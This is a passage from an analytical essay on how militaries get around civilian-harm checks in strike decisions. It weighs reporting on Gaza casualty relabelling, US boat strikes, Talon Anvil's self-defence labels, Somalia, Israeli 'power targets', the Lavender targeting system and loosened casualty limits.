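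An older database kept by the army's Southern Command had put the number of dead militants at around 17,000 in late 2024, without a list of names. A security source told the reporters that such figures were estimates based largely on officers' testimony, and that early in the war the army relied on commanders saying "I killed five terrorists."

Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 dead by May 2025. Counting 8,900 of them as militants gives about five civilian deaths for every militant, while counting 17,000 gives about two, which is close to the ratio Israeli officials had told the public. The Southern Command estimate was several months older, so applying its method to the deaths up to May would probably have widened the difference.

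The smaller count is also incomplete, because it leaves out fighters whom the army killed but could not name, and people who fought without belonging to either group. The intelligence sources thought the true number of dead militants was probably higher than 8,900, which makes the "at least" in the headline hard to justify from the database alone. But the health ministry's total was probably too low as well, and adding the missing dead could raise the civilian share.

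Two local cases, in which the army labelled far more people as terrorists than its evidence covered, suggest how the larger number grew. A battalion in Rafah killed around 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists, though an officer in the battalion testified that all but two were unarmed. In the Netzarim corridor, which cuts across the Gaza Strip, the army announced that one division had killed 200 terrorists, but the newspaper Haaretz investigated and found that only ten could be verified as Hamas operatives. The others in these two cases were not necessarily all civilians, because a member of Hamas's military wing may be a lawful target while unarmed, and some of the 190 unverified people in Netzarim may have been operatives whom nobody could identify.

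An intelligence source who accompanied ground forces told the reporters that "people are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." The source added that, going by one brigade's reports, the army would have killed 200% of the Hamas operatives in the area. Officers had a reason to inflate the numbers. Yossi Sariel, who then commanded the signals intelligence unit, circulated a daily "war dashboard" that counted dead militants as a measure of success. The retired general Itzhak Brik said that commanders lied about how many they had killed because the army judged them by that number.

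The army gave two different answers about the database. It first told +972 Magazine and Local Call that the count was a complex process drawing on many intelligence sources, and did not dispute the findings. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the army said it wanted to "rephrase". It then called the figures incorrect and said they did not reflect the data in its systems, but gave no explanation or alternative number.

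### How false labels spoil a check

Labelling people as combatants after they die can affect later strikes, because developers would need records of past strikes to find out how often a check is wrong. It cannot change whether the strike that killed them passed its checks.

Suppose a program forecast 300 civilian deaths for 100 strikes, and the strikes killed 500 civilians. Half of those civilians were adult men whom the force recorded as fighters, so the record contains only 250 civilian deaths. Engineers who compare the forecast with the record will conclude that the program overestimates civilian deaths, when it actually underestimates them by 40 percent. If they correct the supposed error, they will cut every future forecast by a sixth. For a strike that would kill 18 civilians, the forecast would then drop from 10.8 to 9, and the strike would pass a limit of ten that it previously failed.

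The engineers may be honest. They have tested the software against their best data, and by that measure they have made it more accurate.

Target identification has the same problem. If a program had identified the 200 people in the Netzarim corridor as militants, it would have been right about all 200 according to the army's announcement, but about only ten according to the names Haaretz could verify. Developers who used the announcement to calibrate the program's confidence scores would have trained it to report near-certainty about similar people. A commander could then keep a strict confidence threshold of 0.95 and still approve attacks on almost anyone who resembled them.

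These errors are unlikely to cancel out, because the unit that killed a man can label him a fighter in one report, while correcting the label may require a site visit, a name and relatives willing to talk, often in territory that the force does not control. Comparing the official record with independent counts can signal a problem, though Behram's choice of subjects shows that outside records have gaps too.

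### The boat strikes

The relabelling in the American campaign against alleged drug boats began with President Trump, who on 25 July 2025 authorised military force against foreign criminal groups that the government had designated as terrorist organisations. On 5 August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered lethal strikes on suspected smuggling vessels. Hegseth's order reportedly did not require the military to positively identify any individual before an attack, according to *Opinion & Order* by the federal judge Engelmayer (2026).

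*The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) reports that in the first strike, on 2 September 2025, Admiral Frank Bradley watched live video of a speedboat with 11 men on board, consulted his legal adviser and ordered the attack. Two men survived and drifted on a piece of the hull for roughly 45 minutes. Bradley consulted the adviser again, and another missile killed them. The law of war protects shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting, even if they are enemy combatants, so a combatant label entered before the first missile could not settle whether the second was lawful.

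The campaign was still going on in late 2026. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) reports a strike on 30 November, the 73rd the military had disclosed, and cites an Associated Press count of at least 246 dead. US Southern Command called the six people it killed that day "narco-terrorists" and said confirmed intelligence had shown the vessel was involved in trafficking. It did not give their names or nationalities.

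Outsiders know little about most of the dead. In November 2025 the Associated Press traced several of them to villages in Venezuela, where residents and relatives said the men had been running drugs but were not cartel leaders. The men included a fisherman and a bus driver. If these accounts are right, the intelligence about the cargo could be accurate without showing that anyone on board was a combatant.

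The government's case depends on the claim that the United States is at war with the cartels. In 2025 the administration told Congress that the country was in a non-international armed conflict, meaning a war against an armed group instead of a state, and described the smugglers as unlawful combatants. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel made the legal argument in a secret opinion dated 5 September 2025, three days after the first strike. According to Turse, the opinion treats the drugs themselves as lawful military targets because their sale pays for the cartels' war. A Southern Command spokesman told Turse that every target meets the criteria in the opinion. An official who had read it disagreed and said the military had killed people whom even the opinion did not cover.

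Calling the cargo the target does not settle the status of the crew. In its answers to Savage, the Pentagon said that workers in a munitions factory remain civilians, and that a commander must weigh their deaths before bombing the factory. If the same reasoning applied to a boat, an analyst would have to count the crew as expected civilian deaths unless evidence showed that they belonged to an armed group or were taking a direct part in hostilities. For the first boat, the analyst would have forecast 11 civilian deaths from destroying one load of drugs, or none if the crew were counted as combatants.

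Many critics deny that the boat strikes are part of a war. Harrison (2026), in *The Boat Strikes Aren't Part of a War. They're Murder*, argues that Congress, in debating war powers and war crimes, is missing the simpler point that the president is directing summary executions. The ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* explains that in peacetime the government would have to try arrest first and could use lethal force only as a last resort against a specific, imminent threat to life. In *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea*, Bert (2026), a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, wants Congress to use the annual defence bill to end the strikes. If these critics are right, a check built on the law of war would apply the wrong law to the boats, so no setting of the combatant label would be correct.

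The critics have the stronger case on the public evidence. The government has published little to show that the cartels are fighting a war against the United States, and smuggling drugs is ordinarily a crime, not an act of combat. Its fuller argument remains secret. Engelmayer ruled in September 2026 that the government had adopted the opinion as its "working law", which removed some of the grounds for withholding it. He also ruled that the privilege for presidential communications might still apply. On 27 October he refused to withdraw his order that the government tell him who had seen the opinion, and the government filed further papers in November.

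A machine veto would probably not have stopped these strikes if it had taken its definitions from the same chain of command. Software following the August order would have had no individual identification to check, and software that classed the crews as combatants would have predicted no civilian deaths. Requiring two authorised people for any change to a definition, as Arkin's design does for the laws of war, would not help much either. Executive branch officials generally treat opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel as binding, so both people would be working from the same secret opinion.

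## Relabelling the strike, the building or the place

Relabelling a strike may keep it from being checked at all, whereas a strike with a relabelled person still goes through the check. Every check has a scope, a rule about which attacks it applies to. Suppose the software in the case of the commander's house forecasts civilian deaths only when the cell enters the strike as "planned". If the cell enters "self-defence" instead, the software makes no forecast, and the cell doesn't need to relabel the six men.

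A strike placed outside the check's scope leaves no forecast for an investigator to compare with the actual deaths, whereas the cell that relabelled the men left a forecast of seven civilian deaths on file. Keeping strikes out of the check can also make the software look more accurate than it is, because engineers would measure its errors only on the strikes it checked, and commanders would have kept the doubtful ones out.

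Under other labels, the attack is still checked but against looser rules, for instance because the label changes the legal status of a district or building. Almost all the evidence on these labels comes from human procedures, although AI helped to find targets in Gaza and, from December 2017, in Syria and Somalia.

### Talon Anvil

The best-documented case is Talon Anvil, a secret American strike cell that directed much of the air war against the Islamic State in Syria between 2014 and 2019. *Civilian Deaths Mounted as Secret Unit Pounded ISIS* (Philipps, Schmitt and Mazzetti, New York Times, 2021) draws on anonymous sources, four of whom had dealt with the cell on hundreds of strikes. Commandos from the Army's Delta Force ran it around the clock, at times with fewer than 20 people, as part of a larger special operations unit, Task Force 9.

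Early in the campaign only senior generals from outside Delta could approve strikes, and 74% of sorties returned without dropping a weapon. In late 2016 General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the offensive, gave that authority to commanders on the scene. Within Task Force 9 it effectively passed to the senior enlisted Delta operator on shift, usually a sergeant first class or master sergeant. The procedure for offensive strikes still required the cell to confirm that the people it wanted to hit were enemies and to look for civilians nearby, which often meant flying drones over a target for hours.

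Strikes to protect allied forces from an imminent threat had far fewer restrictions. According to two former members of the task force, in early 2017 the cell started to claim self-defence for nearly every strike, even when the target was miles from any fighting. One of them said the cell reasoned that if it could hit a target on the front line, it could also hit the same kind of target 10 or 100 miles away, because that target might one day be on the front line. According to two officers who knew the classified rules of engagement, the rules included a warning against using self-defence to get around the limits on offensive strikes, but the people who were supposed to follow that warning also chose how to label the strikes.

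According to an earlier article by Philipps and Schmitt, an Air Force officer who reviewed the task force's strikes said that by late 2018 about 80% of them were labelled self-defence, although its soldiers were usually well behind the front. At that rate, a machine veto that covered only offensive strikes would have checked about one strike in five.

A self-defence claim still needed some support in the strike log. Air Force lawyers in Qatar began keeping a spreadsheet that compared the task force's justifications with drone footage. An officer who saw the data said the task force appeared to be adding details that would justify a strike, such as a man with a gun, that the footage did not show. A former Air Force intelligence officer said Delta operators pushed analysts to report weapons where there were none, and asked for a different analyst if one did not see what they wanted.

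The same officer described a strike on the Syrian town of Karama in March 2017. Before dawn, a Talon Anvil operator told the analysts that all civilians had fled and that anyone left was an enemy. Allied ground forces had said one building was a training centre. The cell ordered a self-defence strike without waiting for confirmation, and a drone dropped a 500-pound bomb through the roof. The officer's team saw women and children stagger out, and counted 23 people dead or severely wounded and 30 lightly wounded. A Special Operations official told the newspaper that the cell had killed 16 fighters in the town that day and no civilians.

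Larry Lewis, who had seen the Pentagon's classified figures, said the civilian casualty rate in Syria rose significantly every year the cell operated, and was ten times the rate in similar operations in Afghanistan. The self-defence label cannot explain all of this, because the rise began before 2017. One of the worst examples in the article, the cell's killing of three unarmed men with canvas bags in an olive grove near Manbij in autumn 2016, also happened some months before the reported change. A former task force member, who thought the vast majority of strikes killed only fighters, blamed the bad ones partly on a bias towards hitting and on four-month rotations of commandos with little experience of running a strike cell.

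Some pilots refused to bomb questionable targets in crowded areas, and some members of the cell refused to take part in strikes on people who did not seem to be fighting. CIA officers complained to the Pentagon's inspector general that in about ten incidents the task force had hit targets knowing that civilians would die. The inspector general found all the strikes legal, according to a former officer who reviewed the top secret report. The intelligence officer said he reported the Karama casualties at once and never heard back.

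Two of the former personnel also said that the cell had begun turning drone cameras away from targets shortly before impact, apparently to avoid recording evidence. Another Air Force officer reviewed dozens of strikes that had reportedly killed civilians and often saw the camera jerk away, as if hit by a gust of wind. He came to believe this was deliberate only after seeing it repeatedly. If he was right, investigators had neither a proper pre-strike estimate nor usable video of what the strike did.

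Several current and former senior Special Operations officers denied any widespread pattern of reckless strikes. A senior military official conceded that what counted as an "imminent threat" was extremely subjective and had sometimes led to bad strikes. The official said such strikes were rare and that operators who showed poor judgement lost their posts.

### The dam and the camp

On 26 March 2017 the task force called in a B-52 bomber against the Tabqa Dam, Syria's largest, according to a New York Times investigation that Jordan News reprinted as *A dam in Syria was on a 'No-Strike' list*. The bomber dropped three 2,000-pound bombs, and workers later found one of them unexploded five floors down in the control tower. The dam was on the American no-strike list of protected sites, and a military report had warned that bombing it could cause a flood that might kill tens of thousands of people.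 Commanders high up the chain would normally have decided whether to strike it, but two former senior officials said the task force avoided asking them by calling the strike self-defence.

This evidence is stronger than most of the newspaper's evidence on Talon Anvil because it includes a military document. A report that the Times obtained through a lawsuit gives the purpose of the strikes as "terrain denial" and mentions neither enemy fire nor heavy casualties. Keeping the enemy off ground can be a good military reason to bomb it, but it is not a response to an imminent threat. Central Command, which oversaw the war, denied that anyone had sidestepped procedures. It said it had approved limited strikes on the dam's towers in advance, and that analysis had found the strikes unlikely to damage the dam itself. If so, the task force may have had permission for the attack, but then it is unclear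 why it needed the self-defence procedure.

In Arkin's simulation, the hospital was safe as long as it was on the map. The dam was on the list, but the task force still struck it under an emergency procedure that waived the approval a listed site normally needs.

The other strike killed about 80 people on 18 March 2019 in a camp near Baghuz, where the Islamic State was making its last stand. It was logged as self-defence. Central Command said that allied Syrian forces had reported being under fire and in danger of being overrun. It counted 16 fighters and four civilians among the dead, and said the status of the other 60 was unclear. Three people who had seen video from a high-definition drone told Philipps and Schmitt that it showed two or three armed men, who did not appear to be fighting, near a crowd of women and children. The officer who ordered the strike had used a standard-definition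 camera and saw no civilians.

Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer who had reported the strike as a possible war crime, later told a Senate committee that senior officials had "intentionally and systematically circumvented the deliberate strike process". Common Dreams (2022) reports that General Michael Garrett's 2022 review found delays in reporting the deaths but no violation of the rules of engagement or the law of war. Korsak and Garrett could both be right, because if the rules let an officer claim self-defence based on an ally's report, a strike can comply with them and still bypass the checks that would have shown who was in the camp.

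### Bryant's reply

Wes Bryant argued in his Lieber Institute article that the New York Times had misunderstood the rules. American forces may respond to a hostile act or to "hostile intent", meaning an imminent threat of attack, and they may do so on behalf of designated partners. The rules set no maximum distance from the front for such a threat. Bryant's examples were gun trucks closing in on friendly troops from miles away, artillery within range of those troops, and an enemy commander actively coordinating further attacks. He wrote that a car driving down a road would not qualify unless intelligence about its occupants showed hostile intent.

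Bryant is right that a strike's distance from friendly troops proves little about whether it was self-defence. A programmer who forbade self-defence strikes more than five miles from troops, to prevent misuse of the label, would stop those troops from destroying more distant artillery that was about to shell them. But the enemy in each of Bryant's examples is already attacking or preparing to attack, whereas the former task force members described strikes on targets that might become a threat later. Bryant explains what the rules permit but offers little direct evidence of how Talon Anvil applied them.

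He also cites a 2018 Pentagon review, which found that delegating authority to approve strikes "did not directly cause any increase in civilian casualties". That is a fair answer to anyone who blames Townsend's decision to delegate, but it does not settle the argument about self-defence, because the self-defence label changes what must be established before a strike, whoever approves it. The review covered only strikes from 2015 to 2017, according to the Department of Defense, so it missed Baghuz and the period when the self-defence share reportedly reached 80%. Some of the people who worked on it disagreed with parts of it. Two members of the study group noted that misidentified targets were a main cause of civilian casualties, as the Nuhanovic Foundation records. Lewis also worked on the review, and Khan, another New York Times reporter, writes that the Pentagon quashed his analysis.

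The newspaper's evidence also has weaknesses. People who talk to reporters about a secret unit are likely to be the ones it alarmed, and they remember its worst strikes. The 80% figure could reflect honest labelling, since the task force was supporting allies in a ground offensive and many of its strikes may really have protected them. Still, the sources worked in different parts of the war effort and described the same practice, so the cell probably did use the label to avoid the slower procedure. They could not show how many of the strikes given that label the slower procedure would have stopped. The lawyers' spreadsheet might be the best evidence on that question, but nobody has published it.

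Bryant later joined the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme, where he was chief of civilian harm assessments until cuts pushed him out in 2025, according to The Intercept (2026). In 2022 he had attributed the gap between official and outside casualty counts mainly to confusion and enemy disinformation. But in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), he said that the first response of all commands was "No, we didn't kill civilians." His later statement makes a flat denial like the one about Karama less persuasive, though it does not retract his argument about self-defence.

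### Somalia: defending partners and redrawing the map

In Somalia, the self-defence label also affected whom the United States could fight. On 5 March 2016, American drones and jets struck an al-Shabaab training camp and killed an estimated 150 alleged fighters. Gaston (2019), in *War Powers far from a Hot Battlefield*, recounts that the Pentagon did not consider them covered by Congress's 2001 authorisation for war. It justified the attack, and three others in June, July and November 2015, as the defence of American troops and their African Union partners. Gaston's concern is that troops sent abroad under one legal authority can use self-defence to fight people whom that authority does not cover. A check that accepted the label would be using it to settle both whether the force may fight this enemy at all and whether the rules for planned strikes apply.

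In March 2017 President Trump instead changed the status of the place, designating parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" for at least 180 days. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, for most of the Obama years the military could target suspected al-Shabaab members only if it judged them to be threats to the United States. Within the designated area, it could target anyone it deemed a member, and it needed less coordination with other agencies beforehand. The designation also loosened a rule that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed.

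In software, this could be a single boundary on a map. If two trucks with the same kind of passengers were a mile apart, on opposite sides of it, the check would refuse one strike and approve the other without anyone in the strike cell having to misdescribe anything. The decision behind the boundary would at least be easier to trace than Talon Anvil's labels, because the president had made it.

### Did AI make the strikes in Somalia deadlier?

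Project Maven, the Pentagon AI programme that later produced the Maven Smart System, reached Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, compares the strikes that Airwars attributes to US forces, and its minimum count of civilian deaths, in the two years before Maven arrived and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results.

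| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

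We cannot separate the effect of AI from that of looser rules using these figures. The rules changed in March 2017 and strikes surged in April, months before Maven arrived. *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*, an AFP report in Space Daily, gives Amnesty International's count of 34 strikes in 2017 after the designation, more than in the previous five years combined. The "before" period therefore mixes strikes under the old rules with about eight months of strikes under the new ones. The administration had also let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military was making more use of private contractors.

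Shabibi acknowledges these other causes and writes that isolating the role of AI is close to impossible, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. A better test would compare the months between the designation and Maven's arrival with the months after Maven arrived, when much the same rules applied. But the numbers would be small, and the war was also changing. Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence AI reduced harm, is sound. Strikes under the looser rules might have killed even more people without Maven, or Maven might have made the rules deadlier by finding more targets they could apply to.

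### Buildings and "power targets"

Planners can relabel a building just as they can a person. In 2017, American planners wanted to bomb a house in Mosul that was on a restricted list because it was a home. They concluded from five sources that only Islamic State fighters used it, and removed the restriction. On the day planned for the strike, observers saw three children on the roof. Khan found that the sighting raised doubts about whether only fighters used the house, and the planners sent the file back for review. The next day they added the three children to the casualty estimate. Observers later thought they saw signs of weapons manufacturing, and the strike went ahead. Neighbours and relatives told Khan that it killed 11 members of one family with no ties to the Islamic State.

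The planners may have acted in good faith throughout. The children's presence was evidence about two entries, the number of civilians in the house and the claim that had taken it off the restricted list, but the new estimate corrected only the first. Software that recalculated casualties whenever someone spotted another person could make the same mistake unless it also reviewed the decision to take the building off the list.

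The Israeli army has classed some buildings as "power targets". +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'*, published with Local Call in November 2023, says the category includes residential towers, universities, banks and government offices. According to the army's statements, power targets made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war in Gaza. Three intelligence sources who had worked on such strikes in the past said the strikes were meant to make civilians put pressure on Hamas.

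Each building still needed a military connection. One source said the army had asked for "high-rise buildings with half a floor that can be attributed to Hamas", which might be a spokesman's office or a meeting place. Another said there would always be such a floor, but that it usually lacked the military value to justify bringing down the whole tower.

The result of a check depends on what it treats as the target. Suppose Hamas uses one floor of a ten-storey building. If each floor is a separate object, the check must weigh the loss of nine civilian floors when the tower is destroyed. If the whole tower is a single military object, the estimate of damage to civilian property omits those nine floors. In either case, the check would still count the residents as civilians, provided someone had entered them in its data.

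Army protocol had allowed attacks on power targets only when the buildings were empty, and a source who knew the tactic well said planners assumed that civilian casualties would always be zero. The assumption was reasonable while the army phoned residents, fired warning missiles and watched by drone as people left, which took two or three hours. In October 2023, according to residents, the army bombed the 12-storey Al-Taj building in Gaza City without warning and buried about 120 people. +972 Magazine inferred that the building was a power target. If planning software had kept zero as the default for power targets, it would have forecast no deaths in a building full of families.

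The army did not answer the reporters' questions about specific attacks. It said it attacks military targets, not civilians, that Hamas operates from civilian buildings and uses residents as human shields, and that it had warned people through more than 25,000 live phone calls as well as recorded messages and leaflets. The air force's chief of staff said that every one of these attacks had a legitimate military target, but also that the army had attacked whole neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner". The army's figures show how widely it used the category. The evidence about the category's purpose is weaker, because much of it comes from people describing earlier operations. The magazine also describes Habsora, an AI system that recommends targets, but links it mainly to private homes and does not show that Habsora chose the towers.

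### Wider target categories since 2025

In February 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to decide whom to target outside conventional battlefields. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reports that strikes under President Biden had typically focused on senior leaders of terrorist groups, and that the directive broadened the range of people commanders could attack. Hegseth shared the story with the comment "Correct." A senior defence official told CBS that the change could weaken the groups faster but raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

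The current and former national security personnel who spoke to Allam described a broader shift, in which the administration widened target categories, lowered the level at which officials could authorise lethal force and inflated its threat assessments. The inflated assessments could matter as much as the formal changes, because a claim of self-defence depends on the threat being imminent. Nearly all of them spoke anonymously and the directive is not public, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

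Allam cites a rise in strikes in Somalia from 21 in 2024 to at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term. In Yemen, the Pentagon has accepted that two strikes in 2025, one of them on a port, killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). These figures fit the account of looser rules, but they do not show whether the old rules would have stopped any particular strike.

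Somalia would be a good place to study the effect of labels, because U.S. Africa Command divides its strikes there into "deliberate" ones, which go through several levels of review, and "defensive" ones against imminent danger. The command's public list labels each strike, and a copy kept by Airwars shows two strikes around Bosasso on 27 and 28 August 2025 as "Collective Self-Defense" and one west of Mogadishu on 25 August as "Deliberate". Outsiders could use casualty figures to compare the harm under each label, but the command stopped releasing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025, as DeCamp (2026) notes in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*.

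## Loosening the thresholds

Operators can get a strike approved by loosening a threshold, even when the strike is labeled correctly and nobody has edited the target's status. The two most important thresholds are the confidence threshold, which also controls how many people end up on the target list, and the civilian casualty limit, which applies to each strike on that list.

A strike check needs both a strict casualty limit and a high identification threshold, because each protects people the other does not. If the software mistakes a farmer for a fighter while he is alone in his field, the casualty limit won't protect him, because the forecast of civilian deaths is zero. Even near-perfect identification doesn't protect the children of a man who really is a fighter. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that a high identification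 threshold would reduce deaths from mistaken identity, while a low one "could result in an effectively indiscriminate campaign against a population".

If a force loosens both numbers, the effects multiply. Suppose a strict threshold puts 100 people on a list and a looser one puts 300 on it, while the casualty limit rises from 5 to 20. If the force strikes everyone on the list once, these are the most civilian deaths that the check would allow:

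| | Limit of 5 | Limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 names | 500 | 2,000 |
| 300 names | 1,500 | 6,000 |

Together, the longer list and the higher limit raise the ceiling to 6,000 possible deaths, twelve times the old one. A staff officer who assessed the changes separately would find that the list adds 1,000 and the limit adds 1,500, and might expect a total of 3,000. Actual deaths would be lower than the ceiling, since many targets would have fewer than 20 people around them. But the ceiling leaves out anyone listed by mistake, because the check counts them as fighters.

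Steven Feldstein, who studies military AI at the Carnegie Endowment, noted in a Washington Post article reprinted by the NZ Herald that the Israeli army appeared to have loosened its casualty threshold in Gaza. He said the speed of its AI systems and the questions about their accuracy compounded the problem. The evidence from Gaza concerns partly automated targeting, while the American casualty limits come from human procedures.

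### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli system for finding suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with Local Call, relies on six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war in Gaza. They said the software learned the characteristics of known operatives, then looked for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

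A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and suggests characteristics it could use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. Many civilians lose their phones and flee their homes in a war, so these signs would probably become weaker evidence when an army most wanted to use them.

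Somebody has to choose the score at which a person becomes a target. In a 2023 lecture about a system of this kind, "Col. Yoav", the head of the unit's AI centre, said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." A ranking doesn't show where the fighters end and the civilians begin. A score of 80 also doesn't necessarily mean that 80 in every 100 people with that score are fighters, so the scores alone provide no natural threshold.

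About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred randomly chosen Lavender targets by hand and found that the software was right in about 90% of cases. The army, which had used Lavender as an auxiliary tool, then approved its lists for general use and stopped requiring officers to ask why the software had picked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the target was a man, because the army believed there were no women in the two military wings. At that rate, one person could get through 37,000 names in roughly five working weeks.

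This check could catch a phone that a fighter had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son or brother. B. said that phones passed to other men caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

Lavender produced at most 37,000 potential targets at any one time. B. said the number changed constantly, because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the army defined an operative more broadly, the software began to list police officers and civil defence workers. On days when too few people scored high enough, officers attacked at a lower threshold, while their superiors shouted at them for more targets. If B. is right, this is a plain case of circumvention, because the army lowered the threshold when it ran short of targets, without having learned anything new about the people just below it.

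Operators can lengthen a target list by lowering the cut-off score or by broadening the definition of a target in the training data. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Software trained this way would give higher scores to people who communicate as civil defence workers do, so more of them would pass the same cut-off. An inspector who monitored only the cut-off score would not detect the change.

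The army rejects this account. It told +972 Magazine and Local Call that its AI systems were "auxiliary tools", that an analyst had to examine every target independently, and that no such kill list existed. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* quotes its statement that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports that the army made the same argument in September 2026, saying that highly trained people, not AI, made its targeting decisions.

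A second investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), supports parts of both accounts. Kingsley and several New York Times colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. The article describes Lavender as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses, and does not mention scores. Some units treated a man as a confirmed militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The army denied that this was ever its policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

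Some units therefore probably acted on a listing alone, whatever the policy was. The army's broader denial is hard to reconcile with the lecture, in which the colonel said that the system had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads in May 2021. But nobody outside the army has published a test of the software, a record of the thresholds that officers used on particular days, or the sample behind the 90% figure. The length of the list doesn't prove that the threshold was too low, either, because the classified Israeli database of militants described earlier held 47,653 names, more than Lavender's reported peak.

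### What an average error rate hides

If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list included 3,700 people who were not militants. This estimate is rough because the 10% comes from a sample. If staff had checked 400 people, for example, sampling error would put the true rate between about 7% and 13%, or about 2,600 to 4,800 people.

A larger problem is that an average error rate is a poor guide to errors among the people added by a lower threshold. As an illustration, suppose a stricter threshold would have produced 10,000 names, 2% of them wrong. The rest of the errors would then be among the other 27,000 names.

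| | Names | Wrong names | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the stricter cut-off | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| Added by the looser cut-off | 27,000 | 3,500 | About 13% |
| Whole list | 37,000 | 3,700 | 10% |

An officer deciding whether to lower the bar needs the figures in the middle row. Lowering it adds 23,500 real militants and 3,500 people who are not militants, and each added name is more than six times as likely to be wrong as a name on the shorter list. An officer told only that the software is 90% accurate would not know this. Names closest to the new bar would probably be wrong more often than the added group's average of 13%, because they are the weakest cases in that group.

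For the same reason, an error rate measured at one threshold does not apply at a lower one. The sample that persuaded the army dates from about two weeks into the war, and B. said the threshold kept changing. The 90% figure became less reliable each time the threshold dropped.

A loose definition can also raise the software's measured accuracy. By one account in the magazine, the sample tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, while B. took the 10% to be people outside its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil servants. If the staff who checked the sample counted a police officer as a correct answer, a broader definition would have raised the accuracy figure while putting more people who did no fighting on the list.

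B. defended the statistical approach, saying that everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October and that he trusted the software more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His point is reasonable, since angry soldiers may well be wrong more than 10% of the time, but he was comparing Lavender with the worst kind of human review. In earlier wars, according to the same investigation, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that a man was a senior member of the military wing, then find out where he lived and when he was at home.

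Another officer argued that in war there was no time to do this for every junior militant, so the army had to accept some mistakes. He was probably right about the time, but it was short because the army had decided to hunt tens of thousands of junior militants in their homes, which it had not done before.

### Israel's casualty limits

The Israeli army raised its civilian casualty limit within hours of the Hamas-led attack on 7 October 2023, which killed up to 1,200 people. According to Kingsley, an order that took effect at 1 pm let mid-ranking officers attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. Army protocols already had four risk levels, allowing zero, up to five, up to ten or up to 20 civilian deaths, and the order made the highest level standard. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that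 no civilians would be hurt. They could sometimes risk up to five deaths, and only rarely ten or more. Software could implement an order like this by changing a single setting from one permitted value to another.

The same order widened the list of targets, which came to include lookouts and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds. A casualty limit should depend on what the attack would achieve, so it ought to fall as a force moves on to less important targets. A fixed limit of 20 is the same for a lookout as for a battalion commander. One officer, A., told +972 Magazine that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist". The army replied that it assessed the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each target individually.

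The two investigations differ on the details. One of the magazine's sources put the limit for junior militants at 20 and another at 15. B. said it was 15 in the first week, dropped to five and then rose again. At five, he said, attacks became very difficult because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was at home. A low limit therefore made the army's long list of men to strike at home less useful. When the limit rose, houses that had failed the test could pass it with the same families inside.

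The length of the list also made refusals matter less. C., another of the officers, said that if an attack fell through, they moved on to the next target, because there were "another 36,000 waiting". If a force has more targets than bombs, refusing one strike may mostly mean that the bomb is dropped on a different house. The strike on that house would also have to be within the limit, but a limit of 20 could still allow a large family to be killed.

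An order issued late on 8 October also limited the number of civilians that strikes in Gaza could endanger to 500 a day, equivalent to 25 strikes at the maximum of 20 civilians each. Military officials told the Times that the order was a precaution to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a professor at West Point, warned that officers could have read it as a quota. The army's leaders removed the daily limit after two days, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they thought lawful.

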